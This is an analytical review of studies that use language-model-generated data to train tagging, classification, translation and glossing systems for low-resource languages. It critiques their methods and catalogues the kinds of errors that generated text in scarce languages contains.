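In *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested synthetic data as an addition to human-annotated data, not a replacement for it. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write training sentences in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2.3 million speakers. They then trained models to tag either names or parts of speech (noun, verb and so on).

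Adding 492 synthetic sentences to 4,343 gold ones lowered the Fongbe name-tagging score from 84.17 to 82.36. Adding 499 synthetic sentences to 810 gold ones raised Fongbe part-of-speech accuracy from 85.42% to 85.75%. Hausa provides a rough measure of noise, because the generator produced only two usable sentences for name tagging, yet the score changed by 0.24 points. The Fongbe part-of-speech gain of 0.33 points is barely larger than that, while the name-tagging loss of 1.81 points is much larger and appeared in both training runs.

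Adjovi and colleagues say that the same synthetic data hurt name tagging and helped part-of-speech tagging. But they generated the sentences separately for each task, so the two sets may differ in quality as well as in labels. They checked 50 sentences from each set by hand. About 30% of the name-tagging sentences broke the tagging scheme, for example by continuing a place name that had never begun, while more than 80% of the part-of-speech tags were plausible. Name tagging is also scored more strictly, since a name counts as correct only if its type and both ends are right. A short script could have found the tags that continue a nonexistent name, so at least some of the damage was avoidable.

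Name tagging also depends on conventions that a generator may not follow. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), annotators marked 682 names in a sample of real English text, while a GPT model marked 1,262 in the same text. Many of the model's extra labels were probably for generic references to organisations, which the guidelines exclude. This is a repeated error, and it can occur even in a language that the generator handles very well.

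Parsing maps the grammatical relations between words. Nobody appears to have published a test of a parser trained on analyses written by a language model. *AfriSUD* (2026) comes closest, but it tests language models as parsers of African languages, not as sources of training data. For every word, the model has to give the dictionary form, the part of speech, the word it depends on, and the type of relation, so a ten-word sentence needs 40 correct answers. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 13% of such sentences would be completely correct.

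### Classification, with one label per text

A text classification example needs only one label. Researchers can choose the label first and ask the model for a text that fits it, so a clumsy or misspelled sentence may still have the right label. If errors in the output sequence are the main problem with synthetic data, the gap between synthetic and human-annotated data should be smaller for classification than for sequence tasks.

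Anikina and colleagues tested this in eleven languages with three tasks: identifying which of ten requests a user is making to a voice assistant, sorting sentences into seven topics, and telling positive from negative sentiment. Two sizes each of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 wrote 100 examples per label. The researchers trained the base version of XLM-RoBERTa on these examples alone and compared it with the same model trained on 100 gold examples per label, averaging results over ten runs.

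The best prompting method for each task left an average gap to gold of 5.0 points for requests, 10.0 for topics and 6.7 for sentiment. These gaps are much smaller than the one in Urdu, where the model also had to choose a single label. The number of labels isn't all that matters, since recognising a request to turn down the volume is much easier than recognising the logical relation between two passages.

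Prompting the generator with examples in the target language instead of English usually helped. When the generator also reviewed its own output, target-language examples raised the average score by 2.0 points for requests and 5.7 for sentiment, but only by 0.4 for topics. The topic dataset was translated from English, so its English examples already look much like the target text.

The next table shows the gap to gold, in points of F1, with target-language examples and self-review. A negative number means gold data did better.

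| Language | Requests | Topics | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | −6.0 | −10.0 | −6.7 |
| German | −3.4 | −8.8 | +1.0 |
| Swahili | −10.6 | −13.3 | −14.7 |
| Welsh | −19.4 | −10.8 | −4.4 |

Anikina and colleagues single out Welsh as an especially hard case, with an average gap of 11.5 points. The gap for Swahili is slightly larger, at 12.9 points, although they class it as a medium-resource language. The small Welsh gap in sentiment is weak evidence that synthetic data works well, because even gold data scored only 58.8, not far above the roughly 50 expected from random guessing with two equally common labels.

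### What self-review removes

Self-review raised average scores by 1.5 points for requests, 1.9 for topics and 2.9 for sentiment when the prompt included target-language examples. The rejected examples included texts in the wrong language and texts only loosely related to their label. Both problems are easier to spot than a wrong morpheme boundary.

The rejection rate itself is a poor guide to quality. The table shows results for Welsh requests when the prompt also described each label.

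| Generator | Rejected by the generator | F1 without review | F1 with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 77.7 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65% | 65.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 71.0 | 79.4 |

Llama 3 8B rejected almost as many of its examples as the Gemma models did, but this did not improve its results. Llama 3 70B rejected only 2%, although its unreviewed examples scored 79.9, not much better than those of the 8B model.

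Some evidence suggests that language models judge labels better than they produce them. In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), a study of name tagging in Luxembourgish, models agreed with human judgements of label quality almost as well as people agreed with each other. When the models wrote the labels themselves, even GPT-5 was inconsistent.

In *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) question whether cleaner examples train better models. They compared five ways of choosing 64 synthetic texts to add to 64 gold ones in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. A language model judged 90% of the labels correct in the cleanest selection and 77% in an unfiltered one, but the models trained on them scored almost the same, at 16.3 and 16.7 out of 100. Across the tasks and languages, the average rank correlation between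 judged correctness and score was 0.04.

Those scores are too low to settle the matter. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), Vangala, Peddi and colleagues used 100 gold examples from the same news dataset to train a simple model that counts short letter sequences. It scored 84.5 in Amharic, 77.5 in Yoruba, 73.6 in Hausa and 47.7 in Swahili. The best news score among the main selections that Ha Xuan and colleagues compare is 34.2. Their classifier seems to have learned very little from any of the data, and they ran each setting only once, so differences in quality would have been hard to detect.

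### Small models that outperform their generator

If a language model can write examples for a task, a researcher could also have it do the task directly. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* compares these two uses of Llama 3 70B on the same languages and main tasks as Anikina and colleagues. Smaller models trained on about 50 synthetic examples in total matched or outperformed Llama on average. XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on all the synthetic data beat Llama by an average of 13 points in low-resource languages and 5 to 6 points in English and German.

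XLM-RoBERTa outperformed Llama by up to 40 points at recognising requests in low-resource languages, but never on sentiment. One reason may be that Llama had ten gold examples per label when it wrote the data and none when it classified the test texts. It had to infer what a label such as "datetime_convert" covers, while the small model learned this indirectly from the gold examples. The labels for positive and negative sentiment need less explanation. Giving Llama the same gold examples during classification would have shown how much of XLM-RoBERTa's advantage came from them.

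Synthetic data did about as well as human-labelled data up to roughly 100 examples. After that, scores with human data kept rising while those with synthetic data levelled off. At 400 examples, scores with human data were higher by up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in high-resource ones. Training on synthetic examples also failed more often, with some runs scoring worse than chance.

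The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of diversity. This fits the similar plateaus in the other studies, at about 1,000 sentences for name tagging and 50 to 60 examples per label for Azerbaijani and Welsh classification. But the researchers did not vary diversity to test the explanation, and repeated label errors could also produce a plateau.

### The price of a human label

Human and synthetic examples don't cost the same. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two by price for training general chat models. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget tested for both, but its benefit levelled off well before $1,000. Human data became competitive only at about $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of three models. These prices may not apply to low-resource languages, where generated text is worse and few people can check it.

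People can label text quickly for simple classification. Vangala and colleagues estimate that a native speaker can label 500 news items by topic in a working day. With 400 labels, their simple model reached 90% of its full-data score on average across 16 languages, most of them African. Adding labelled news in other languages to 25 labels in the target language raised F1 by 20 points on average. In 12 of the 16 languages, the result matched what 100 to 400 target-language labels achieved alone, but the benefit of adding other languages was gone by 800 labels.

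With no target-language labels, transfer from one other language closed a median of only 13% of the gap between guessing the most common topic and training on the target language. Transfer worked much better in Kamath and Vajjala's experiments, where the downstream model had already learned from text in many languages. How hard the transfer baseline is to beat therefore depends on the downstream model as well as the languages.

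Experts can also spend their time writing rules. *R2T* (2025) uses an expert's rules about a language to train a tagger. Its part-of-speech model tagged 98.2% of words correctly without any labelled training sentences. A name tagger trained first with rules and then on 50 labelled sentences outperformed AfriBERTa, a model pretrained on African languages, when AfriBERTa was trained on 300 labelled sentences.

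## Translation experiments

A clumsy sentence can still be a usable classification example, but in a translation example the whole sentence has to match its counterpart. Generated translations seem to help more when the generator is better at the language. GPT-4o's translations into Icelandic and Georgian improved every existing model that was trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, wrote sentences in three languages it is much worse at, and training on them raised the average score in one language and lowered it in the other two.

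### Two million sentences per language

In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to translate the English part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, into Basque, Scottish Gaelic, Icelandic, Georgian, Macedonian, Somali and Ukrainian. They chose these languages partly because GPT-4o had produced usable translations in a pilot test, so the results may not apply to languages it translates poorly. Only the non-English side of each sentence pair is synthetic. After filtering, each language had between 2.0 and 2.4 million pairs. The whole dataset cost about $5,000.

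Instead of translating the text, GPT-4o sometimes wrote in the target language that its training data ended in October 2023. This happened about 9,000 times in Georgian and 4,000 times in Ukrainian. To remove these statements, the researchers deleted every Georgian and Ukrainian line that contained "2023".

Native speakers of five of the languages each rated 100 random translations from 0 to 100. In Macedonian and Ukrainian, more than 92% of the translations scored 80 or higher. In Basque and Icelandic, only about 40% scored above 60, and roughly 30% scored below 40, which the rating guide defines as hard to understand, with major loss of meaning. In Georgian, about 40% scored below 40. These figures are rough because Georgian and Macedonian had only one rater each. The team found no raters for Scottish Gaelic or Somali.

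Translating whole paragraphs at a time may have hurt the Georgian data. In the pilot, GPT-4o's chrF score for Georgian was 51.3 on single sentences but 42.4 on five-sentence passages, while its scores for most other languages were higher on passages.

### Gains over existing translation models

De Gibert and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on the synthetic pairs and also used the pairs to fine-tune three existing models: OPUS-MT, a family of free translation models; NLLB, a model from Meta that covers about 200 languages; and Llama 3.2 3B, a general language model. They tested the models on FLORES+, a set of general encyclopedic sentences with human translations. The table shows chrF scores for translation from English.

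| Language | GPT-4o itself | Small model from scratch | OPUS-MT before | OPUS-MT after | NLLB before | NLLB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 57.10 | 53.00 | 54.99 | 55.68 | 52.05 | 56.32 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 53.24 | 51.10 | 41.60 | 52.07 | 49.94 | 51.81 |
| Icelandic | 55.94 | 49.91 | 51.97 | 53.80 | 47.98 | 52.93 |
| Georgian | 51.84 | 49.49 | 42.69 | 50.16 | 48.31 | 52.75 |
| Macedonian | 64.45 | 57.72 | 64.45 | 61.99 | 60.13 | 62.32 |
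| Somali | 46.82 | 45.10 | 44.20 | 46.35 | 45.90 | 46.14 |
| Ukrainian | 60.88 | 51.71 | 60.14 | 56.98 | 54.44 | 57.13 |

The small model, which has 60 million parameters and was trained only on GPT-4o's translations, outperformed the original NLLB in four of the seven languages, even though NLLB is more than 20 times larger. The small model was therefore able to learn a lot even from low-rated translations.

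OPUS-MT gained most in the languages where GPT-4o was far ahead of it. GPT-4o led by 11.6 points in Scottish Gaelic, where fine-tuning added 10.5 points, and by 9.2 in Georgian, where fine-tuning added 7.5. In Macedonian the two models had the same score, and in Ukrainian GPT-4o led by less than a point. Fine-tuning lowered OPUS-MT's score in both, although these languages had the best-rated translations. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a low starting score leaves room for both a larger lead and a larger gain. But the information argument also predicts it, because a generator can only add information that the downstream model lacks. Training on parliamentary language may also have made OPUS-MT worse at encyclopedic text.

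De Gibert and colleagues, by contrast, observe that the languages with the noisiest synthetic data (Scottish Gaelic, Georgian and Somali) gained the most, and conclude that models tolerate more noise when real data is scarcer. They therefore advise prioritizing volume over perfection when generating data. OPUS-MT's results fit this advice, but NLLB's do not. NLLB gained 2.95 points on average, and of the three noisy languages only Georgian gained more. Somali gained 0.24 points, which is not statistically significant.

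Some of the largest gains also look smaller when compared with existing models. The team used English to pair the new translations with Europarl's existing Finnish text, then trained models to translate directly between Finnish and Somali. OPUS-MT's Somali-to-Finnish score rose by 21.64 points, from 15.86 to 37.50. The original NLLB scored 39.66 without any of the new data.

Llama gained about 20 points on average but still scored lower than the small model in every language. De Gibert and colleagues advise against using general language models for low-resource translation. This advice may be too strong, because Llama's training run covered about 800,000 examples, at most 40% of the available pairs.

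### Synthetic translations and web data

For three languages, de Gibert and colleagues compared GPT-4o's translations with sentence pairs from HPLT, a European project that searches web pages for sentences that appear to be translations of each other. They trained the same small model on each dataset and on both together.

| | Basque | Icelandic | Macedonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs (millions) | 2.14 | 2.35 | 2.03 |
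| HPLT pairs (millions) | 1.49 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| chrF, synthetic only | 53.00 | 49.91 | 57.72 |
| chrF, HPLT only | 54.63 | 50.60 | 62.09 |
| chrF, both | 56.20 | 53.39 | 62.92 |

In Basque, training on the synthetic set gave a score 1.6 points lower than training on the web set, even though the synthetic set was over 40% larger. Translation errors could explain this, but so could the subject matter, since web pages cover far more topics than parliamentary debates. Training on both sets gave the best score in all three languages. This is good evidence that synthetic translations can improve results when added to a large real dataset, at least in languages GPT-4o handles fairly well. The experiment doesn't show whether adding the same number of web pairs instead would have helped more.

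The benefit of adding more synthetic data shrank quickly. Increasing the share of the Basque data used for training from 10% to 50% raised the score by 8.7 points, but increasing it from 50% to 100% added only 1.4 points.

Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) used translation on a much larger scale in *HPLT 3.0*. They machine-translated English web text into 36 languages and language variants, producing about 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used compact translation models because these need less compute than large language models. They report encouraging results from small trials but call for deeper study of the benefits and risks.

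### Sentences built from grammar books

Most endangered languages have no large body of translated text, and generators have been trained on little or no text in them. But many have a grammar book, in which a linguist describes the rules and illustrates them with translated sentences. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (July 2026), Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues tested whether a generator could turn such a book into training data. They chose Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia; Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland; and Mandan, a critically endangered language of the United States whose long words combine many morphemes.

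Their method works as follows.

1. A small classifier, trained on about 200 hand-labeled lines per language, finds the example sentences, glosses and translations in the book's PDF.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts grammatical rules from the text and rewrites each as a short piece of pseudo-code. One Kalamang rule, for example, attaches *=at* to the object of a verb. This produced 399 rules for Kalamang, 144 for Tuatschin and 519 for Mandan.
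3. A script goes through 400 example sentences, picks a word in each that is also in the dictionary, and finds up to 20 replacements of the same word class. It ranks them by how similar their English definitions are to that of the original word.
4. Gemini receives the sentence, a replacement word and some relevant grammar. It writes the new sentence, adjusting endings where necessary, and an English translation.
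5. The researchers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Flash itself on these pairs and test how well it translates 500 other sentences from the same book into English.

The experiments varied the class of the replaced word (noun, verb, adverb, or adjective and numeral), the form of the grammar in the prompt (extracted rules or whole sections of the book), and the number of replacements per sentence (5, 10, 15 or 20). This gave 32 configurations per language (4 × 2 × 4), with about 1,900 to 7,660 training pairs each. The baseline was Gemini fine-tuned on the 750 to 900 real sentences from the book. The table shows chrF++ scores.

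| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini without training | 11.27 | 22.28 | 10.47 |
| Trained on real sentences | 12.68 | 26.39 | 13.09 |
| Trained on synthetic data, average of 32 | 14.71 | 25.44 | 10.44 |
| Trained on synthetic data, best of 32 | 21.48 | 31.68 | 16.40 |
| Share of the 32 that beat the real sentences | 75% | 59% | 16% |
| No training, rules in the prompt | 25.32 | 21.49 | 9.75 |
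| No training, grammar sections in the prompt | 27.76 | 23.48 | 11.24 |

On average, synthetic data scored two points higher than the real sentences in Kalamang and one point lower in Tuatschin. In Mandan, it was no better than no training.

The models apparently trained only on the synthetic pairs, since the training set sizes match the number of those pairs. If so, the synthetic data replaced the real data instead of adding to it, as the term "augmentation" would suggest. The synthetic data also came from only 400 of the roughly 800 available sentences. On the other hand, the synthetic sets were up to about nine times larger than the real one, and no control run repeated the real sentences to match the amount of training.

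All the scores are low in absolute terms. The best Kalamang model translated a sentence meaning "That tooth of yours is bad" as "All the lobsters are dead." Ravikumar and colleagues did not have native speakers check the translations, and they say the systems are not good enough to release.

### The best of 32 scores

The gains of 8.8, 5.3 and 3.3 points highlighted in the paper's summary come from the best configuration in each language. Ravikumar and colleagues describe no development set for choosing a configuration, so they appear to have chosen these by their scores on the 500 test sentences. They also don't mention repeating any runs. The highest of 32 noisy scores will usually be well above average even if all the configurations are equally good.

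A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large this effect could be. The standard error of the Kalamang average is 0.75. A standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number, so

standard deviation ≈ 0.75 × √32 ≈ 4.24

The highest of 32 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

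expected best score ≈ 14.71 + 2.07 × 4.24 ≈ 23.5

The actual best score, 21.48, is lower than that. The same calculation gives 37.7 for Tuatschin and 17.2 for Mandan, again higher than the actual best scores. The best score alone is therefore not evidence that its configuration is better than the others.

The standard deviation includes any real differences between the configurations, so the calculation does not prove that they are all equally good. The scores are also not normally distributed. A few very bad runs increase the standard deviation and therefore the expected best score.

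Other results suggest that chance played a large part, though. For Kalamang verbs with extracted rules, the score was 7.8 with 5 replacements per sentence, 13.8 with 10, 4.8 with 15, and 15.6 with 20. Since each training set contains all the smaller ones, the drop at 15 and the recovery at 20 are more likely due to unstable training than to the added replacements, especially as 4.8 is far below what Gemini scored without any training.

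The baseline may be just as unstable. If it came from a single run, and such runs typically vary by even half of the 4.24 points, the two-point average gain in Kalamang could be due to an unusually low baseline score.

Averages over many configurations are more reliable than the best score. In Kalamang, the 16 configurations with whole grammar sections beat the baseline by 3.55 points on average, and the 16 with extracted rules beat it by 0.52. The difference between the two groups is about twice its standard error and doesn't depend on the baseline. The sections also contain example sentences, which may have helped Gemini more than the rules did. In Tuatschin, all eight configurations with 15 replacements beat the baseline, by 2.15 points on average. Those with five replacements scored 7.13 points below it on average, mostly because of three failed runs.

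### Grammar in the prompt

The best approach for Kalamang was to include relevant grammar sections in each test prompt, without any training. Gemini scored 27.76 this way, six points above the best configuration trained on synthetic exercises written from the grammar book.

However, the prompts with grammar also included dictionary entries for words in the test sentence, while the fine-tuned models received only the sentence. A fine-tuned model can't translate a word that was missing from its training data, unless it learned the word elsewhere. The grammar sections might also have contained some of the test sentences, since both came from the same book and the paper doesn't mention removing them. But such overlap can't explain most of the prompts' advantage, because prompts with extracted rules instead of sections still scored 25.32.

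Grammar in the prompt helped far less in the other two languages, Tuatschin and Mandan. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that grammar helps most when the model has no prior ability in the language. This could explain the result for Tuatschin, in which Gemini already had some ability, but not for Mandan, in which it had almost none. The dictionaries may better explain the difference. The Kalamang dictionary has 2,558 entries, while the Mandan one has 459 and comes from a separate comparative dictionary because the grammar has no glossary.

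Some people want a small model that runs without a commercial service, and prompting doesn't give them one. Ravikumar and colleagues point out that their synthetic sentences could be used to train such models, but they did not test this.

### Annotations instead of translations

With 20 replacements per sentence, none of the eight Mandan configurations beat the baseline, and they scored an average of 3.71 points below it. The researchers found that the model had begun to write grammatical annotations instead of English translations. They conclude that with too much synthetic data, the model learned the form of the glosses in its training examples rather than how to translate.

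The volume of data is probably only part of the cause. The average loss was almost as large with five replacements, at 3.36 points, and one very bad run accounts for some of the loss with 20. Annotations also appeared in the output of models trained on other sets. The best Mandan model translated a phrase meaning "My land" as "1sg.poss-pro land", in which the first part glosses a first-person possessive pronoun. Ravikumar and colleagues trace this error to noise in the extracted sentences. The best Tuatschin model output a description of a verb's person and tense in place of one translation.

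The synthetic data contains similar text. One published Mandan example has the English translation "I (acting on you) sneeze", which reads like a linguist's note. If the extraction step extracts a gloss as a translation, or Gemini copies the style of a gloss, each extra replacement repeats the same error, so the errors don't cancel out, as in the earlier example of a rare affix.

Mandan's small dictionary may have made this worse. Its 459 entries are split among several word classes, which leaves few good replacements. The script ranks replacements by similarity, so the last five of 20 are the least suitable. The method also doesn't check whether words belong together. Another published example translates as "He sneezed in back of", and the researchers found transitive verb endings attached to intransitive stems.

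Even the best Kalamang configuration contains doubtful pairs. One seed sentence is *mu pas sem=ten=at koup*, "They hugged the scared woman." The script replaced *ten*, which means "bad" when it stands alone, with other adjectives such as *bes*, "good", but *ten* is probably a grammatical ending on *sem*, "scared", here. The new sentences keep *sem*, but their translations no longer mention that the woman is scared. Choosing the wrong word to replace can affect all 20 sentences made from a seed.

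Ravikumar and colleagues also report that rare grammatical features remain under-represented, because the synthetic data draws mainly on common dictionary entries. Templates add to the problem, since changing *woman* to *man* in 20 copies of a sentence leaves its tense, word order and most of its endings unchanged. A construction that appears in 1% of the seeds will appear in about 1% of the output, and one that appears in none will normally stay absent even if the book describes it in detail. The training data may therefore lack examples of some of the 519 Mandan rules that were extracted.

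### Giving the generator a word list

Generators sometimes invent words when they translate into languages with little available text. Using a dictionary can reduce this, and dictionaries or word lists exist for far more languages than large collections of text do. The October 2026 study by Sinanta and colleagues tested this approach in six Southeast Asian languages. It used Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini as generators, all smaller and cheaper models from 2025 and 2026.

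For each new text, the prompt contained three human-written examples and 300 dictionary words with their meanings. Thirty of the words were common, and the rest related to a single topic so that they could plausibly occur together. The generator could choose which words to use. Two native speakers per language then rated the fluency of the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The table shows average ratings for 15-word sentences.

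| Language | Topic only | Human-written examples | Examples and word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.02 |
| Javanese | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.87 |

The word list helped in the three languages where the generators were weakest but made the text worse in Vietnamese and Javanese. Raters reported that the Vietnamese dictionary included uncommon words and lacked familiar ones. The Javanese dictionary mostly covers the Yogyakarta dialect, and the rater spoke a different one. A generator that is strong in a language may write more naturally without a word list.

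In Hitu, the share of words missing from the dictionary fell from 61% with examples alone to 6% with the word list. This measure favors the method, because the words came from the same dictionary used to score the results. Fluency ratings, which don't depend on the dictionary, improved less. The average Hitu sentence was rated 2.87, still slightly below "fair", which the rating guide defines as clear in meaning but with some errors or awkwardness.

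Sinanta and colleagues did not train any model on these texts, so nobody knows whether the texts would improve translation. The texts are also in only one language, and each sentence would need a correct English counterpart to serve as translation data.

### Sign language with a fixed vocabulary

In *Corpus Augmentation for Sign Language Translation via LLM-Guided Video Stitching*, Robotka, Rák and colleagues (2026) did train a model on vocabulary-constrained data, with better controls than most of the studies above. The model translates videos of German Sign Language from television weather forecasts into written German. Each of the 7,096 training videos has glosses that name its signs in order, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,085 glosses.

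The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini this vocabulary and 500 real examples, and asked it for new German sentences with matching sequences of signs. A script rejected any sequence with a sign outside the vocabulary, though the remaining examples could still have the wrong sign order or translation. The script then cut clips of the individual signs from the training videos and joined them in the new order, using a single signer for each sentence.

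The results are BLEU-4 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how much a model's translation overlaps with a human translation in sequences of up to four words. Each score is the average of three training runs.

| Training data | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Real videos | 21.38 |
| Real videos, each used twice as often | 21.17 |
| Real videos plus 7,000 stitched videos of the original sentences | 20.04 |
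| Real videos plus 7,000 stitched videos of new sentences | 24.30 |

The second row rules out extra training as the cause of the gain. The third shows that stitched clips alone don't help and may do slight harm. The gain must therefore come from the new sentences, and it is several times larger than the variation between runs.

It's less clear what the model learned from the new sentences. The generator writes German very well, and weather forecasts use a narrow range of phrases. The model may have become better at recognising signs in new combinations, or just at writing German weather sentences. Pairing the new sentences with the wrong videos would have helped show which explanation was right, much as random strings did in the inflection experiments.

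The benefit also depended on when the synthetic data was introduced in training. In shorter, single-run tests, using stitched videos in an earlier pretraining stage reduced the score to about 11. Robotka and colleagues suggest that the model learned visual features that fit the abrupt cuts between clips but did not carry over to continuous signing. Choosing clips with smoother transitions during the later training stage also lowered the score, by about a point, perhaps because the script kept selecting the same few clips.

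The prompt listed all 1,085 signs, but the 7,000 new sentences used only 627 of them. The other 458 became a smaller share of the training data, and the researchers did not report separate scores for sentences that contain them.

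## Inspection of what language models write in scarce languages

A script can reject a sign or word that is missing from a list, as in the sign-language experiment, but a person has to read the rest to check that it is correct. Few of the training experiments went beyond a spot check. Adjovi and colleagues read 50 sentences from each of their sets, and Yang and Nicolai report no check of GPT-4o's words. The best evidence on what language models get wrong in scarce languages comes from translation and glossing, where linguists have read the output or compared it with human answers.

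### Kinds of hallucinated structure

The examples in the table come from three studies. *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) examines translations from English into Irish by two OpenAI models. *Prompt and circumstance* (Elsner and Liu, 2025) examines GPT-4o's glosses of sentences in seven languages. *CWoMP* (Alper, Rice and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained for glossing. Its own model, also called CWoMP, builds its answers from a list of known morphemes, while GlossLM can write any gloss.

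| Error | Example | What is wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent morpheme | Irish *laigeas*, for "bending moments" | It looks Irish, but no part of it means anything | Castilho and colleagues |
| Nonexistent label | PST.UW on a Tsez verb | The Tsez data uses PST.UNW, for past events that the speaker did not witness | Alper and colleagues |
| Real morphemes in an impossible combination | Gitksan *hlimoo-'m-'m*, "help-us-us" | The ending for "us" should appear once | Alper and colleagues |
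| Wrong sound change | Irish *athsraitheadh*, roughly "re-sequencing" | The *s* should soften to *sh* after the prefix *ath-* | Castilho and colleagues |
| Correct form, wrong label | Tsez *oqno*, labelled as a subordinate verb | It is the main verb of its sentence | Elsner and Liu |
| Drift into a larger language | Irish *tendeann*, for "tends" | The stem is English | Castilho and colleagues |

The experiments with random stems suggest that some of these errors would do more harm in a training set than others. *Tend-eann* has a real Irish ending with the boundary in the right place, while the doubled Gitksan ending would train a model on a pattern that the language does not have.

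Language models can also invent rules. Elsner and Liu showed GPT-4o pairs of Tsez sentences in which the same verb form was the main verb in one and subordinate in the other, and asked it to write instructions for telling them apart. One instruction applied the subordinate label to verbs in conditional clauses, for which Tsez has separate forms. Overall, the instructions reduced errors involving subordinate labels from 391 to 346, but they also caused the error with *oqno*. The sentence means "Hussein gave a greeting and went into the house", and GPT-4o took "gave" for the main verb because the English translation suggests it, although the main verb in Tsez comes last.

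### Invented words in Irish

Castilho and colleagues chose texts likely to lead to invented words, because a pilot test on general news had produced none. They used two science news articles and a technical talk, 225 sentences in total, and counted only nouns and verbs. The model names below are their names for two versions of ChatGPT.

| Model | Invented nouns | Invented verbs | Per 1,000 tokens | Share that follow Irish rules |
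|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 15 | 6 | 0.86 | 71% |
| GPT-4.0 Mini | 48 | 4 | 2.14 | 40% |

An invented word follows the rules if its endings, spelling and consonant changes would be right for a real word. For "we sequenced", GPT-4.0 wrote *shraitheamar*, which uses the noun *sraith* ("series") as a verb, with the first consonant softened for the past tense and the correct ending for "we", but Irish has no such verb. The Mini model's *aknowimid*, for "you know", contains a *k*, which the Irish alphabet lacks, and an ending from the wrong class of verbs.

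Other invented words follow the rules of word formation but have the wrong meaning. The Mini model translated "windmill" as *gaothmhoill*, which combines the words for "wind" and "delay", probably because *moill* resembles "mill". Castilho and colleagues found no official translation for "microcontroller". GPT-4.0's *micririaltóir* is a sensible attempt, but its second half means a person who controls something, not a device.

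Of the 73 invented words, 36 follow Irish rules. If a generator wrote such words for a segmentation dataset, about half might do no harm, or might even help as random stems do. Invented words would do much more harm in a dictionary or textbook. Castilho and colleagues warn that casual readers could mistake many of them for real Irish, and that they resemble the words learners make up.

Fewer than one invented word per thousand tokens is a low rate for texts chosen because they were likely to elicit invented words. But the rate may be higher in Gitksan or Natügu, which have far less text online than Irish, a language that also has dictionaries and a national terminology database. The count also leaves out real words used wrongly.

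### How well prompted models label morphemes

Writing a correct training example requires knowledge of morpheme boundaries and meanings. Glossing tests much of this knowledge, and its output can be checked against a gold answer. The two tasks differ somewhat, because a generator that builds a word from listed morphemes may already have their labels, while a glossing model has to recognise the morphemes in a finished word.

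Ginn, Hulden and Palmer (2024), in *Can we teach language models to gloss endangered languages?*, gave a language model up to 100 glossed sentences in the prompt and asked it to gloss a new one. They compared four language models from 2024 with the winner of the 2023 SIGMORPHON competition, a small model built for glossing. The winner scored higher in Lezgi, Natügu and Uspanteko. In Gitksan, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 6.5 points higher than the winner, which labelled only about 12% of the morphemes correctly.

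Elsner and Liu tried a more targeted method, in which GPT-4o glossed one word at a time. They gave it the sentence's translation, up to six similar examples, and a list of the word's most common glosses in the gold data. The table shows the percentage of words glossed correctly. "Lookup" gives each word its most common gloss in the training data. "Best of three" takes the best of three suggestions from GPT-4o, which requires knowing the right answer.

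| Language | Lookup | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, best of three | 2023 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 20.05 | 25.52 | 28.13 | 21.09 |
| Lezgi | 25.80 | 76.19 | 82.70 | 78.78 |
| Natügu | 42.47 | 73.33 | 76.12 | 81.04 |
| Nyangbo | 77.77 | 78.52 | 88.93 | 85.34 |
| Tsez | 69.39 | 75.28 | 84.37 | 80.96 |
| Uspanteko | 69.11 | 65.32 | 76.34 | 73.39 |
| Arapaho (GPT-4o: first 100 sentences) | 71.59 | 66.19 | 71.02 | 78.79 |

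GPT-4o outscored the winner only in Gitksan, where it still got three words in four wrong. When Elsner and Liu scored morphemes instead of whole words, the winner was ahead in all seven languages. In Uspanteko and Arapaho, GPT-4o did worse than lookup on whole words, although they write that it always did better. It did poorly in Uspanteko partly because it wrote some glosses in English instead of Spanish, including "woman" 31 times.

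The best-of-three scores are higher than the winner's in five languages. This is encouraging for a linguist who can choose among suggestions, but a synthetic dataset contains whichever answer the generator wrote, even if it is wrong.

Yang and Nicolai's experiment used the same seven languages and the same generator, GPT-4o. The three languages with GPT-4o's lowest word scores (Gitksan, Uspanteko and Arapaho) had the three largest gains from synthetic data. If the synthetic words helped because GPT-4o knew the languages, the gains should be larger where it glosses better. The pattern is weaker with morpheme scores, because GPT-4o's second-lowest score was on Natügu, where synthetic data did not help the joint model. Seven noisy results cannot establish a trend, but they do not support the explanation that GPT-4o's knowledge of the languages caused the gains.

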